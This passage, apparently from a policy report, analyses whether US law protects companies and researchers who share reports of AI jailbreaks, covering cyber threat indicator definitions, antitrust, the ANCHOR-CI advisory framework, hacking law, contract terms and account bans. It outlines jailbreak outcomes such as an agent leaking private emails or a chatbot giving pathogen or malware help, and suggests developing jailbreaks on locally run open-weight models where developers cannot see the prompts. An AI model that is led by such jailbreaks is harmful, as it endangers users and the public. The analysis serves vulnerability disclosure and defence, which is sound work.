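Under the law, a cyber threat indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A security control protects against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. Whether the law protects a jailbreak report therefore depends largely on whether safety training and filters count as security controls.

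If a prompt makes an AI agent send a customer's private emails to a stranger, a report of it should qualify because the prompt harms the confidentiality of information. It is much harder to argue that a report qualifies when a prompt makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen. No data has leaked and the system still works, so the harm lies outside the computer. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the attacker has undermined the model's integrity by making it act against its developer's instructions, but a company can't be sure that a judge would agree.

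The law also excludes any action that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service from its definition of a threat. Developers ban jailbreaking in their terms, so an opponent could argue that a jailbreak only breaches those terms and is therefore not a threat. The exclusion doesn't apply to vulnerabilities, which weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it.

A jailbreak that makes a model write working malicious software is a borderline case. The software threatens other people's computers, so its code would probably count as an indicator. The case for counting the prompt that produced it is weaker, although a developer could argue that sharing the prompt helps others prevent an attack.

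On this reading, legal protection is least certain for reports about biological weapons, one of the Frontier Model Forum's main concerns. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to update them. Adding attacks on a model's safety mechanisms to them, as Senator Warner's bill does for its own purposes, would remove most of the doubt.

Exchanging jailbreaks would usually be legal even without the law's antitrust protection. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies were unlikely to run into antitrust problems by sharing cybersecurity information if the sharing was properly designed. Rivals can't learn what a company plans to charge from the technical details of an attack. The antitrust risk grows if developers also agree on how strict their filters should be or when to release a model, since both affect how they compete. A coordinator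 can reduce that risk by limiting discussions to the flaw and the publication date, and by letting each company choose its own fix.

### The end of CIPAC and the gap in ANCHOR-CI

Companies also need to be able to talk to the government in private. US law normally requires a federal agency that takes advice from an outside group to hold open meetings and publish records. From 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) avoided these requirements through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a legal framework that let operators of critical infrastructure discuss weaknesses with officials privately. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025.

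Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, can make these meetings private again, because the secretary of homeland security can legally exempt an advisory group from the rules on openness. Only Congress, however, can protect participants from lawsuits, so a company that describes a flaw at an ANCHOR-CI meeting would have to rely on the 2015 law, which may not cover jailbreaks and has an expiry date.

An AI-ISAC built on ANCHOR-CI would have the same gap. A power company could tell officials in a private meeting that a chatbot had given an attacker instructions for disabling the company's equipment. But the meeting's privacy would be no defense if the chatbot's developer later sued over the disclosure, or if a customer claimed that the company had known of the danger and done nothing.

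### The exposure of outside researchers

The 2015 law was written mainly for companies, but it also covers individuals, so the university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models might have some protection for sharing it. The law does not protect the earlier testing unless the developer agreed to it, and researchers usually get into trouble for the testing.

Criminal prosecution is unlikely for ordinary jailbreaks. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to a computer. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people with permission to use a system don't exceed their authorized access under the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who types prompts into their own chatbot account has permission to use it. The Justice Department also told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge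 people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't bind private companies, and it applies less clearly to someone testing a model for bias. A researcher whose prompt exposed other users' conversations would face more legal risk and would be safer stopping as soon as that became clear.

Breach of contract is a more realistic risk. The researcher has probably accepted the terms of all five developers that host their models. Developers may also describe unwelcome prompting as hacking. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts. But that was a commercial dispute with a powerful opponent, and a student who reported a flaw privately would probably get a friendlier response.

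The most likely penalty for a researcher is a closed account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was testing how closely its pictures copied films. Suspending an account costs the developer nothing and doesn't require a court, but it can end a research project, and it prevents the researcher from checking whether a promised fix works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because it thought much of the researchers' difficulty came from companies' terms and account bans.

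Reporting anonymously doesn't fully protect the researcher. CERT/CC can withhold their name, but the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for the prompt and find the account that sent it. The open-weight model is safer to test because the researcher can run a copy on a university computer, where the developer can't see the prompts. It would make sense to develop the jailbreak there and send the hosted models only the prompts needed to confirm that it works on them.

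Developers could remove most of these risks by promising not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report what they find. But one developer's promise gives limited protection to a researcher whose jailbreak works on models from six developers. A shared center could write a single promise and ask every company involved in its cases to sign it, so that researchers would have one set of rules to follow. A company that refused would still receive warnings, since its users need protection, but the center could publish the refusal so that researchers knew the risk before they began testing.
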